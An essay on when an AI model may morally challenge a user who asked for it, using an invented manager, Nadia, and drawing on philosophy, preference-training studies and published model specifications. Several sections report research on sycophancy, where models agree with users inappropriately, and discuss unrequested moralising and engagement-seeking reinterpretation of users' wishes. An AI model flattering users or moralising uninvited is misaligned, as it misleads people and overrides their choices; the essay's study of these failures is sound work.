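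It is harder to explain how someone can want to live by a value they don't yet grasp. Suppose that years ago Nadia's first manager, Grace, took the blame for one of Nadia's mistakes. Nadia admired her for it but also thought it slightly foolish, and she still can't say exactly what was good about it. She now wants to become that sort of manager. She can't use the values she already has to work out what this requires, because she doesn't yet see what Grace saw.

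Callard uses the term "aspiration" for the effort to acquire a new value. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) presents the difficulty of aspiration as a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from someone's old values, they are only working out what they were already committed to. If it doesn't, the change seems to be something that happens to them rather than something they do.

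Callard's answer is that people can partly grasp a value and know that their grasp is incomplete. They then act on what *Proleptic Reasons* calls a proleptic, or anticipatory, reason, which they will fully understand only later. Callard gives the example of someone who pinches herself to stay awake at a concert. A music lover wouldn't need to, so the pinching makes sense only as a step towards loving music. On this view, the person she is trying to become sets the standard for judging her progress.

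This explains why Nadia might want someone else to hold her to a standard. Callard observes that aspirants can't confidently judge how well they are doing, so they let others assess them. Nadia will miss some of her excuses because they don't look like excuses to her yet. The assistant could ask, "What would Grace have told the director?" That would point her to an example she already admires and leave her to work out why it is admirable. Callard thinks others can help with this work but can't do it for the aspirant.

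If Nadia is an aspirant, the premise about authority becomes harder to defend. Callard thinks aspiration doesn't fit Frankfurt's framework, because an aspirant is caught between the outlook she is leaving and the one she is trying to acquire, and doesn't fully identify with either. The authority of Nadia's wish would then have to come from the value she is trying to learn, rather than from a commitment she has already settled. She might be wrong that there is anything to learn, since Grace may really have just been foolish.

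Callard also points out that aspirants pay too much attention to themselves. Someone who is trying to become kind may be so worried about her progress that she barely notices the person she has hurt. "Is this the manager you want to be?" could have that effect on Nadia, while a question about Owen is more likely to make her think about him.

### Can criticism be made to order?

Manzini and colleagues worry that people will get used to assistants that offer only as much friction as is comfortable. In their view, genuine friction comes from another person resisting what one wants. Nadia chose the subject of the assistant's challenges and can presumably turn them off, so the criticism she receives might be just another product designed to please her.

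However, asking for criticism is different from deciding its content. A company can choose and pay its auditor without writing the auditor's findings. Nadia asked to have excuses pointed out, but she didn't ask to hear that her message would leave Owen with the blame, and she may have hoped that nobody would notice.

Callard criticises a "consumer model" of education for a related reason. An ideal consumer knows what she wants before she enters the shop, and doesn't go out for milk and return with magazines. Students can't be consumers of this kind, because they go to college partly to learn what is worth wanting. Callard's best teacher would often respond to her with only "Another sentence". Callard would panic, thinking she had nothing more to say, and then find a sentence she couldn't have asked for when she chose the class.

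Callard therefore thinks that teaching isn't simply a service to needs that exist independently of it. The same is true of some moral challenges. Challenging an aspirant isn't a service if a service has to deliver what the customer has already specified. It is closer to good coaching, but people ordinarily say they pay for a coach's services.

For criticism to be real, the assistant must be free to reach a conclusion the user doesn't want, and also to find nothing wrong. If Owen had altered the list after Nadia approved it, her explanation would be fair, and an assistant that still accused her of making excuses would be criticizing her only because she had asked it to.

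This reply doesn't answer the whole objection. Owen could object to the message as someone who would suffer from it, whereas an assistant can only describe his position. Nadia also couldn't change how Owen responded by adjusting a setting. Manzini and colleagues point out that developers have commercial incentives to satisfy users' short-term wants. Preference training might therefore produce challenges that people enjoy, such as "Are you being too hard on yourself?", which sounds searching but is often a compliment. Even if requested criticism can be genuine, commercial assistants may not provide it.

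### If every wish can be reinterpreted

A more serious worry is that the argument could justify almost anything. If an assistant may act on what Nadia wants on reflection instead of what she says now, it could describe flattery as serving her wish for confidence and nagging as serving her wish to improve. A company that wanted longer conversations could decide that its users deeply wanted to talk. Callard's account may make such claims easier to defend, because an assistant could always reply that Nadia will understand later.

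As Ji's model suggested, Nadia's behaviour alone won't rule out these interpretations. Gabriel describes a related problem called degeneracy. When an AI tries to infer someone's aims from their actions, it will find many reward functions, or ways of scoring outcomes, under which those actions were the best choice. Suppose Nadia closes the window every time the assistant questions her. She may hate the questions, or she may be leaving to talk to Owen. An assistant or developer with an interest in the answer can pick whichever explanation suits them.

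To avoid this, the service argument needs some limits on how the assistant interprets a user's wishes. The assistant should have evidence for the wish besides its own desire to give a certain reply, and the wish should be specific enough that some replies would fail to satisfy it. Nadia's instruction meets both conditions, since she typed it herself and flattery, refusals or comments about her diet would not satisfy it. A supposed deep wish to talk meets neither, because the assistant has no such evidence for it and any long conversation would satisfy it.

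Nadia must also be able to show that the assistant is wrong about her wishes. An assistant that is trying to do what she wants, in Christiano's sense, has to treat its view of them as a guess. If it took her agreement as proof that she wants to be challenged, and her objections as proof that she needs more challenge, it would no longer be trying to find out what she wants.

Aspiration makes this harder, because an aspirant's present objections may come from the outlook she is trying to leave. The assistant can still rely on Nadia's partial grasp of the value, such as her admiration for Grace. If Nadia says she has reconsidered and no longer admires what Grace did, the assistant shouldn't answer that a wiser Nadia would disagree, because it can't consult that later person and Nadia may never become her.

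As Christman's condition suggests, it also matters whether the assistant helped create the wish. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) warns that closer relationships with AI may make it harder to align AI with people's shifting preferences and values. If a company had encouraged Nadia to believe that she chronically made excuses, just to keep her using its product, it would be doing what Gabriel and colleagues call favouring the developer at the expense of the user.

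### Where the argument stops

The service argument applies only to challenges that the user's wish covers. Nadia asked to hear about excuses. If she wants a recipe for beef stew, her instruction gives the assistant no reason to bring up animal welfare, though Tomas's would. Her wish also doesn't cover a lecture on leadership, or a fourth question after she has answered three.

The argument also gives no reason to challenge people who don't have the wish. Suppose another manager, Marcus, asks for the same kind of message about a colleague. He has thought about whether he wants moral questions from software and decided that he doesn't. Questioning him can't be a service in the argument's sense. Manzini and colleagues make a similar allowance. They want developers to build assistants that can support personal growth, but they explicitly don't suggest that every user should want one for that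 purpose.

Marcus's colleague would still take the blame for something that wasn't his fault. Gabriel and colleagues argue that there must be limits on what users can get AI systems to do to other people, and they count an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours the user at society's expense. They also recognise the opposite failure, restricting the user too much for society's sake. A short question that leaves the decision to Marcus seems unlikely to restrict him too much.

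The harm to Marcus's colleague, like the harm to Owen, is a reason to speak up whatever the user wants. The assistant should tell Marcus that it is concerned about his colleague, because it would be misleading to say it was asking for his own good. With Nadia, it can truthfully mention both Owen and her instruction. If Marcus asked for a note to his running group with the same small lie as Nadia's, the assistant would have neither reason to question him and could write the note.

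## How could an assistant find out that a user has the wish?

If Nadia had never given her instruction, she and Marcus could look identical to an assistant. Both might ask for a message that leaves a colleague with the blame, type "just write it", and give a thumbs-down when the assistant asks whether the message is fair. Yet Nadia wants such questions on reflection, even though she dislikes them in the moment, while Marcus doesn't want them at all. Economists call this an identification problem. Two different situations produce the same data, so more data of the same kind doesn't help tell them apart.

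Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the difficulty precise:

P(wish | evidence) / P(no wish | evidence) = [P(wish) / P(no wish)] × [P(evidence | wish) / P(evidence | no wish)]

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the user has the wish divided by its probability if they don't. If Nadia and Marcus are equally likely to give a thumbs-down, the ratio is 1, and even a thousand ratings won't help the assistant work out whether a user has the wish. It needs evidence that is more common from people with the wish than from people without it.

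### What ratings hide

Preference training relies heavily on evidence that poorly distinguishes users who have the wish from those who don't. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and fitted a model to predict the raters' choices from those labels. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

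This kind of analysis can show what raters chose, but not what they would have endorsed on reflection. The measured preference for agreement includes both raters who wanted only agreement and raters who chose it but wished they could tolerate an objection.

The rater often isn't the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that the crowdworkers behind the dataset Sharma used had to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. A crowdworker standing in for Nadia wouldn't know what she told her assistant months ago, and has no stake in whether she becomes an honest manager. In the human comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, the preference for validating answers was stronger when the user had shown little openness to disagreement. Ratings therefore favour agreement most when a user says something like "just write it".

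Even ratings that perfectly captured every user's wish might not fix this, because most of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues measured was there before preference training began. A developer might still have to undo that earlier sycophancy.

### Training on later judgments

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed when the rating happens. They trained chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In ordinary preference training, an evaluator rates the advice when the chat ends. In their method, a language model first simulates what happens next, such as a customer buying a television and discovering that it lacks the resolution the chatbot promised. The evaluator rates the advice only after seeing this.

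Liang and colleagues scored the customer's real benefit as −1 for a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Training the chatbot on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed the real benefit below zero, while training it on hindsight ratings raised both. A language model gave the ratings during training, but the team also ran a study with people, who were more satisfied with the hindsight-trained chatbot and did better with it.

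The method would only partly help Nadia. The outcome of her message depends on luck, unlike whether a television has the right resolution. If the simulated director never checks who approved the price list, a draft without comments looks excellent in hindsight. Hindsight helps when someone has mispredicted the consequences, but Nadia could predict them perfectly and still be conflicted about the question. A simulation could describe how she feels about herself a month later, but whoever built it would have to assume an answer to the question at issue.

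Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that developers offer an optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being, and ask the people who use it follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would at first use the answers only to evaluate models, and would train on them once the measures had proved valid. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to assign credit over long periods. If Nadia regrets in March a message she sent in January, it isn't obvious which of the assistant's replies contributed. The paper suggests training a separate model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its early part, which would give developers a more frequent signal, though someone would still have to decide what a good outcome is.

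Developers can also replace human raters with an AI judge that follows a written rubric, and a rubric could in principle describe what people endorse on reflection. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy, the supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that validated users' views and penalised replies that challenged them. The team then trained a small model on rubrics for 20 values that they had picked as likely to cause trouble. For every value, emphasising it produced more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it, by about 3 percentage points on average. A developer who wanted a supportive assistant could therefore end up with one that doesn't challenge Nadia as she wishes, even without using human ratings.

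### Users in two minds

The same problem came up earlier with social media. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform sincerely wants its users to be happy, so any failure in their model comes from misreading behaviour, not greed.

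In the model, a user looks at one item after another, and two "systems" share control. System 1 is impulsive. With probability p, an item hooks it and the user carries on automatically. Otherwise system 2, which is thoughtful and looks ahead, decides whether to stay. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability q. While it is interested, it gets an average value v from each item, and every item costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected number of items in a session, T, and the expected net benefit to system 2, S, are:

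T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The second term in each formula covers the items the user looks at after system 2 has lost interest. These items lengthen the session but make the user worse off.

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. With q at 1/2 and p at 0, the average session lasts 2 items and gives the user a benefit of 2. If the platform finds content that holds system 2's interest longer, raising q to 2/3, sessions grow to 3 items and the benefit rises to 3. If it instead finds content that is harder to put down, raising p to 1/2 with q still at 1/2, sessions also grow to 3 items but the benefit falls to 1. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these changes apart. If p rises to 2/3, sessions reach their maximum of 4 items and the benefit falls to zero. Any further increase in p makes the user quit altogether.

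For an assistant, ratings and return visits correspond to session length, and the appeal of being told one is right corresponds to p. The comparison is limited because Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that system 2 holds the user's actual preferences. Ruth's considered request to have every message checked for selfishness gives reason to doubt that it always does.

They suggest that a platform could survey a small number of users to find out for which kinds of content its behavioural data can be trusted. They also suggest asking people how long they want to spend on the platform and comparing that with how long they do spend, or seeing whether they switch on tools that limit their own use, such as reminders to take a break. An assistant could offer a similar setting for moral challenge. Someone who leaves it on for months while giving the individual challenges low ratings is behaving as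 Nadia might but Marcus wouldn't, unless they have forgotten that the setting exists.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether software can learn what people would like to want. The researchers asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They also asked whether people would read each article now or save it for later. They trained models on the responses that could predict both kinds of preference for new people without asking them the two questions.

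In the main experiment, some of the 6,488 participants received the article they were predicted to actually want most, and others received the article they were predicted to ideally want most. The two recommendations differed for 2,504 of the participants. For example, the ideal-preference system was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the actual-preference system was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal.

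| Measure | Article people actually wanted | Article people ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

In this study, an ideal preference is one that a person wants to have, which is very close to a second-order desire, so the experiment suggests that the identification problem can sometimes be solved. The developers asked one group of people a second question and let everyone save articles, which may reveal something different from wanting to read them now. But being offered an article on pensions is much less personal than being asked whether you are treating a colleague fairly. Some people may also have called an article ideal only because they thought they ought to want it.

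### Instructions and general phrases

An assistant can often rely on what users have told it, but "be honest" is among the least informative things they can say. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of 1,500 written answers from people in 75 countries, 49% asked for truthfulness, but they defined it differently. A user could mean that the assistant shouldn't invent prices, that it should admit when their prose is clumsy, or that it should object when they behave badly. Someone who asks "be honest, was I wrong?" may be hoping to hear "no". The analysis also found that people often distinguish between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, and a short phrase rarely makes clear which they mean.

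A general request such as "be honest" can still improve an assistant's answers. Sharma and colleagues took a model that Anthropic used to score answers during training and used its scores to choose among candidate answers. The chosen answers were more truthful when they also showed the model a dialogue in which a person explicitly asked for truthful replies. So Nadia may get more accurate answers by saying "be honest", but the assistant learns little from the phrase about whether she wants to be morally challenged.

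Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared general and specific statements directly. They used a dataset in which 1,396 people said how much they valued seven qualities, such as factuality and helpfulness, and then rated 29,347 replies from 21 models. People who gave a quality high priority didn't reliably reward the textual features that the researchers had chosen to represent it, but they did favour models that other people perceived as strong on that quality. Specific requests about length were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, while people's general priorities didn't predict how they would treat length.

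This is some reason to trust "tell me when I am making excuses" more than "be honest". But Chen and colleagues judged people's statements by how well they matched the ratings. That test makes sense for length, because someone who asks for a short answer is usually glad to get one. It would be the wrong test for Nadia, whose instruction could be sincere and still match none of her ratings.

Besides being open to several readings, Nadia's standing instruction may be out of date, copied from somebody's list of useful prompts, or badly worded. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), people wrote instructions for an AI that would choose between lotteries for them. The AI predicted their later choices less well from these instructions than from ones another AI had written in the same situation. An assistant could help by proposing a more exact version for Nadia to accept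 or reject, such as "I'll ask one question when a message seems to shift blame onto someone else". But it should wait for her to raise the subject, or it may end up recording its own suggestion instead of her wish.

### Asking the user

If the assistant isn't sure what Nadia wants, it can ask. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) describes an early method in which language models ask users open-ended questions, because people find it hard to describe their own preferences unprompted. Newer methods are designed to need fewer questions. *VISTA* (2026) estimates a person's values from a few survey answers, chooses the next question by how much its answer should help predict other responses, and can stop early if the first answers were informative.

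*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that preferences tend to go together. People who want detailed explanations often like worked examples too, so an assistant can use the answer to one question to guess the answers to others it hasn't asked. In tests with simulated users, the resulting replies matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system that had learned to ask questions by trial and error. These preferences concerned the style of explanations in subjects such as medicine and mathematics. It isn't known which preferences go with the wish for moral challenge, and a user who wants blunt comments on their writing might not want any comments on their marriage.

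Asking can also make replies worse. Bose and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which 29% of leading models' attempts to discover users' preferences led to replies that suited the users less well than a generic reply would have.

Asking whether a user wants to be morally challenged can itself challenge them, a problem that questions about style don't have. If the assistant waits until the occasion arises and asks Nadia, "Would you like me to ask whether this is fair to Owen?", it has more or less made the challenge already. She would also be answering in the same mood in which she said "just write it", so her answer might reveal only her present preference.

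It makes more sense to ask at a quiet time and in general terms, but then people may give whichever answer sounds better, since few of us like to say we would rather not hear about our faults. The assistant can reduce this pressure by describing a concrete case and presenting both answers as acceptable: "Some people want me to mention it when a message leaves someone else with the blame, and others just want the draft. Which would you prefer?" Anderson and colleagues similarly propose letting users choose between a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks with them, and a coach that challenges them. Users wouldn't have to admit a weakness to choose any of these roles, and people without the wish would have little reason to pick the coach.

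The assistant also has to decide whether a question is worth the interruption. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks only when the expected improvement from the answer outweighs the burden of asking. The system lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answer in each case, and compares the value of acting after an answer with the value of acting now. In a test on household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

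Their system also considers acting first and letting the user correct it, which is often better than asking when mistakes are easy to correct. In most tasks a correction resolves the uncertainty, as when an assistant books a table for seven and the user says "eight". An assistant that challenged Nadia first and waited for a correction would learn less, because the correction would be ambiguous. Marcus would say "stop lecturing me", and Nadia might say it too, while wincing.

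### Memory and behaviour

An assistant that remembers past conversations can combine many small clues. Perhaps Nadia once came back the next morning to rewrite a message, or thanked the assistant for a question she had first dismissed. Memory also preserves her standing instruction from one month to the next.

However, information about the user can make an assistant more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a message that invited unwarranted agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The models also agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that showed little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those that showed a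 lot.

An assistant that knew Nadia well might therefore be more likely to tell her she was right, especially when she sounded impatient. The experiment used invented users and didn't include a stored request for challenge, which could have the opposite effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers withhold or rewrite profiles when a task calls for disagreement. It would help to store Nadia's instruction in her own words, apart from the summary of her opinions and tastes, because shortening it to "values directness" would lose the details of what she asked for.

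Users' actions are harder to fake than their statements and can be surprisingly informative. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, 267 people chose between pairs of lotteries, and an AI then tried to predict their later choices. It was right 74% of the time when it had seen their earlier choices and 71% when it had only their written instructions. Two earlier choices were as useful as the instructions. When participants had to decide whether the AI should rely on their choices or their instructions, they picked the better option about as often as they would have by guessing.

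Ellis and Huang used people's later choices to measure what they wanted, which is reasonable for lotteries. If Nadia has always cut moral questions short, the same method would correctly predict that she will do so again. That prediction would count as a success, even though it reflected only her present preference and not her wish to be challenged.

Ellis and Huang repeated the experiment with a second model. When people's instructions conflicted with their choices, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the instructions. Nadia's record contains such a conflict, so whether her assistant acts on her wish may depend partly on which company's model she uses.

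Some behaviour separates the two groups better. After the question about Owen, Nadia might add "I approved the list" to the draft and then give the question a thumbs-down. That suggests the challenge appealed to a desire she already had, although she might also have added the line because she feared the director would find out. An assistant usually can't see what happens after she copies the draft into her email.

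### Asking afterwards

Asking for feedback later avoids the worst of the timing problem. A day after the exchange, the assistant could ask whether Nadia was glad it had raised the point about Owen. By then she will have sent the message and will no longer be in a hurry.

Her answer would still be imperfect evidence. She may wish the assistant had pressed harder if Owen has since lost his job, or think the question was fussy if nothing happened. Some people will justify whatever they did. Those who hated the challenge most may have stopped using the assistant, so the replies would make challenges look more welcome than they were. The follow-up also reminds Nadia of Owen, so it is a second challenge. Anderson and colleagues concede that follow-up answers can be sparse and biased, and that collecting them raises privacy concerns. They therefore want users to opt in and developers to collect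 as little data as possible.

If the challenge caused Nadia to approve of it, that may not matter much for deciding whether to challenge her again, but it matters a great deal if a developer uses her approval to justify the first challenge.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 40% of users want their assistant to challenge them morally. An assistant that knows nothing about a new user would then start with a probability of 0.4 that the user has this wish. Each row of the table shows how one piece of evidence would change that probability.

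| Evidence | Probability of the evidence if the user has the wish | Probability if the user doesn't | New probability of the wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user says "be honest" | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| The user gives a specific standing instruction | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| The user gives a bad rating after a challenge | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.33 |

For a user who writes the standing instruction, the probability of having the wish is (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.02) = 0.12 / 0.132, or about 0.91. Most people with the wish never write such an instruction, but people without the wish almost never do, and the ratio between the two rates determines how much the instruction raises the estimate. People with the wish say "be honest" far more often than they write a standing instruction, but it barely changes the estimate because people without the wish say it nearly as often.

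The bad rating lowers the probability only from 0.4 to about 0.33, since most people with the wish also give bad ratings. If Nadia has already given her instruction, a bad rating lowers it from 0.91 to 0.88. A good rating would be stronger evidence, because 40% of people with the wish give one, compared with 20% of people without it. It would raise the probability from 0.4 to 0.57.

Whether to challenge also depends on what is at stake. Suppose that challenging someone who has the wish is worth 4, challenging someone who lacks it costs 6, and saying nothing is worth 0. If p is now the probability that the user has the wish, the expected value of a challenge is

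4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6,

which is positive only when p is above 0.6. The assistant should challenge a user who has given the standing instruction and stay silent with one who has only said "be honest".

If the probability that a user wants to be challenged is 0.4, a challenge has an expected value of −2, so without more information the assistant should say nothing and get 0. Now suppose that it can ask whether the user wants to be challenged, and that users answer truthfully. There is a 40% chance that the user says yes and the assistant gains 4, and a 60% chance that the user says no and the assistant stays silent. Asking is therefore worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and the assistant should ask if the time and irritation involved amount to less than that. With a user who has given the standing instruction, asking is worth only about 0.55, because the assistant would challenge anyway and the answer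 would rarely change what it does.

Asking is much less valuable if some people say yes because it is the flattering answer. If 90% of people with the wish say yes, but so do 30% of people without it, a yes raises the probability that a user has the wish from 0.4 to 0.67. That is still high enough to justify a challenge, but the assistant will now challenge some people who don't want it. The value of asking falls from 1.6 to 0.36, so whether the question is worth asking can depend on its wording and timing.

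These values leave out the effects on other people. If a challenge also does an expected 2 units of good for someone like Owen, whether or not the user wants to be challenged, the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.4, and "be honest" would be enough to meet it. In the running group case, where nobody else loses much, the threshold stays close to 0.6.

The starting probability of 0.4 is the least certain number, because nobody knows how common the wish is. If only 10% of users have it, a specific standing instruction still raises the probability to about 0.63, just above the threshold, while "be honest" raises it only to 0.13. The first result depends more on how rarely people without the wish write such an instruction. If 10% of them wrote one, perhaps because a prompt against flattery had become fashionable online, it would raise the probability from 0.1 to only 0.25, and the assistant should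 ask what the user meant by it.

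## May an assistant act on a wish the user has never expressed?

Suppose Nadia never gave her instruction, but the assistant has good evidence that she would welcome a moral challenge, and the probability that she would is above the threshold for speaking. Challenging her is then reasonable given the odds, but she hasn't agreed to it. Borrowing a neighbour's car without asking can be wrong even if the borrower is 90% sure the neighbour wouldn't mind.

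The untrue note to her running group is the better test, because the harm to Owen would be a reason for the assistant to speak up regardless of what she wanted.

The assistant might be relying on any of three facts. First, Nadia may already have the wish but never have mentioned it. For example, she may have said she was sick of her own excuses in a letter to her sister that the assistant helped her write last week. Second, she may not have the wish but would form it if she thought about it calmly and knew more. Third, the assistant may know only that most users want to be challenged.

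If a user already wants to be challenged but hasn't said so, the assistant can find out by asking her. Whether she would want it on reflection depends on hypothetical conditions that somebody has to choose. She might form the wish after an hour's thought and drop it after a week's. She also may not share the wish of the majority. If 70% of users want to be challenged, an assistant that challenges everyone will also challenge the 30% who don't, and the 70% can't consent for them. A majority's wish can justify a default, but only if people can easily ask for something else.

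### When hypothetical consent matters

Hypothetical consent is consent that a person hasn't given but would give if asked under suitable conditions. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubted that it could bind anyone. He wrote in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In his example, he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday if asked, but on Tuesday he discovered it was valuable. Nobody could make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday.

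Yet hypothetical consent does seem to matter when a doctor treats an unconscious patient. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), David Enoch tries to explain both reactions by separating two concerns that people call autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word about one's affairs, and non-alienation is living in accordance with one's deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can't give someone sovereignty, because a decision she would have made is not one she made. But it can make a moral difference to non-alienation, because the way others treat her can fit or clash with her commitments even if nobody asked her. If an unconscious patient's faith forbids blood transfusions, her doctors can't give her the last word, but they can avoid treating her in a way that conflicts with her faith.

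Nadia can answer, so the assistant doesn't have the doctors' excuse for not asking. She decides what the note says and whether to send it. On Enoch's account, the assistant couldn't defend rewriting or withholding the note by arguing that she would have agreed. A question leaves both decisions with her, so the more important issue is whether the question fits her commitments. The letter to her sister suggests that she cares about honesty even in small things. The assistant could write the note and add, "You could also just say you didn't feel like coming. Would that be better?"

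It would be different if the assistant began questioning every excuse she made. What sort of assistant she has is plausibly for her to decide, and the assistant can ask her. Enoch's distinction therefore seems to allow an occasional question on the strength of an unspoken wish, but not a regular practice, though the line between the two isn't sharp. Marcus could say that he should also decide who comments on his conduct, and that even one uninvited question takes that decision away from him.

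Some critics consider hypothetical consent redundant. They argue that if Nadia would agree to the question because it would help her be honest, the help is enough to justify asking it. But suppose the question would help two people equally, and one cares about being honest even in small matters while the other considers white lies good manners. Only the first would agree to the question, which seems to be a reason to ask the first person and not the second.

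This reply works only if Nadia would agree because of commitments she has now. If she would agree only after reflection had changed her values, her consent would show what suits the person she might become. The majority's wishes give even less support, because they are only weak evidence of her commitments.

### Advice from a better-informed self

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives a more exact account of what it means to want something on reflection. It describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has full and vivid knowledge of his body and circumstances and reasons without error, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. For Railton, what is good for a person depends on what such an adviser would want the person to want if the adviser were about to be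 in the person's actual position. The adviser's wishes for himself don't count, since they could be useless to someone who knows less.

Nadia-Plus would know how the running group reacts to excuses, where small lies have led Nadia before, and how Nadia takes criticism at the end of a long day. She might want Nadia to want the question, or she might know that it would irritate Nadia into dropping the group, and prefer that the assistant say nothing. So Railton's theory doesn't give an assistant general permission to challenge people. It also covers only what is good for someone, not what others may do about it. A waiter who guessed what was wrong with Lonnie could suggest water, but it would be odd for the waiter to refuse him the milk.

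David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that such an adviser is possible. To compare the lives open to a person, the adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside. But some experiences depend on ignorance of others. Sobel's example is the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what else society offers. An adviser who lived each life in turn would bring memories to it that the person whose life it is would lack. If she forgot each life before starting the next, it is unclear how she would compare them. Part of what is at stake for Nadia may be the experience of relying on her own conscience without prompts, which an adviser who remembers a thousand prompted evenings can't easily recover.

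Sobel also worries that an adviser with so much knowledge might view the actual person's life as we would view the prospect of living with severe brain damage. Advice based on that view may not be in the person's interest.

Connie Rosati objects in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that taking in that much information would change someone's personality, and the person they are now may see no reason to accept the verdict of the person they would become. Nadia-Plus might be so unflappable that she would recommend a challenge every day, and Nadia could reasonably ask why someone so different from her should have a say in her life.

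An assistant can't consult Nadia-Plus, so it can only guess what she would think, and the more it idealises Nadia, the harder that guess is to check. A smaller idealisation is safer, such as asking what Nadia would think if she remembered the letter to her sister. The assistant can check that guess by reminding her of the letter and seeing what she thinks. Sobel's and Rosati's objections have little force here, because Nadia is plainly still herself when she remembers a letter. But an assistant that idealises her so little can't claim to know what is best for her.

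### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

Developers have to choose defaults for users who haven't expressed a wish. In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues apply a reflective test mainly to dependence on Claude, writing that it matters whether people "would endorse this reliance on reflection". Some people who ask for code also want to learn programming, so Claude has to consider whether a particular user does.

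The constitution doesn't treat this test as permission to challenge users morally. It lists lecturing or moralising when nobody asked among the faults of an overcautious assistant, and it reserves very blunt feedback for users who ask for it. Its strict honesty rules cover Claude's own sincere statements, while its harm rules govern whether Claude should help a user deceive someone. Claude would therefore have a reason to mention that Owen will take the blame, but little reason to question the note to the running group.

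Its case against flattery appeals to honesty, care and what people have learned about being good for one another. Amanda Askell, a lead author, gave similar reasons in an interview for Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). She described saying something hard to hear as a way of showing care, and added that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic". That last remark is about what people generally want, but it supports tact at least as much as challenge.

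OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the rules for its models in the *Model Spec*. In the 2025 version, it gave avoiding paternalism as one reason for making many defaults weak enough for context alone to override. It published a new version on 29 October 2026 and wrote in the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions while remaining faithful to what people intend.

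The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". It tells the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. For instance, a user might regret sending an angry email, and the model can mention this when appropriate. But the model must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

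This is close to the approach that Enoch's distinction supports. A predicted wish can be a reason for the assistant to ask a question, but the user still decides. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and give little guidance in hard cases. The angry email may be one of the easy cases, since most people have regretted sending one. People disagree much more about whether an assistant should comment on a white lie to a running group.

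OpenAI's other defaults have different justifications. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. That follows from honesty, whatever the user wants. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the Model Spec explains human agency as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care as including attention to the circumstances of everyone affected. Those affected would include Owen.

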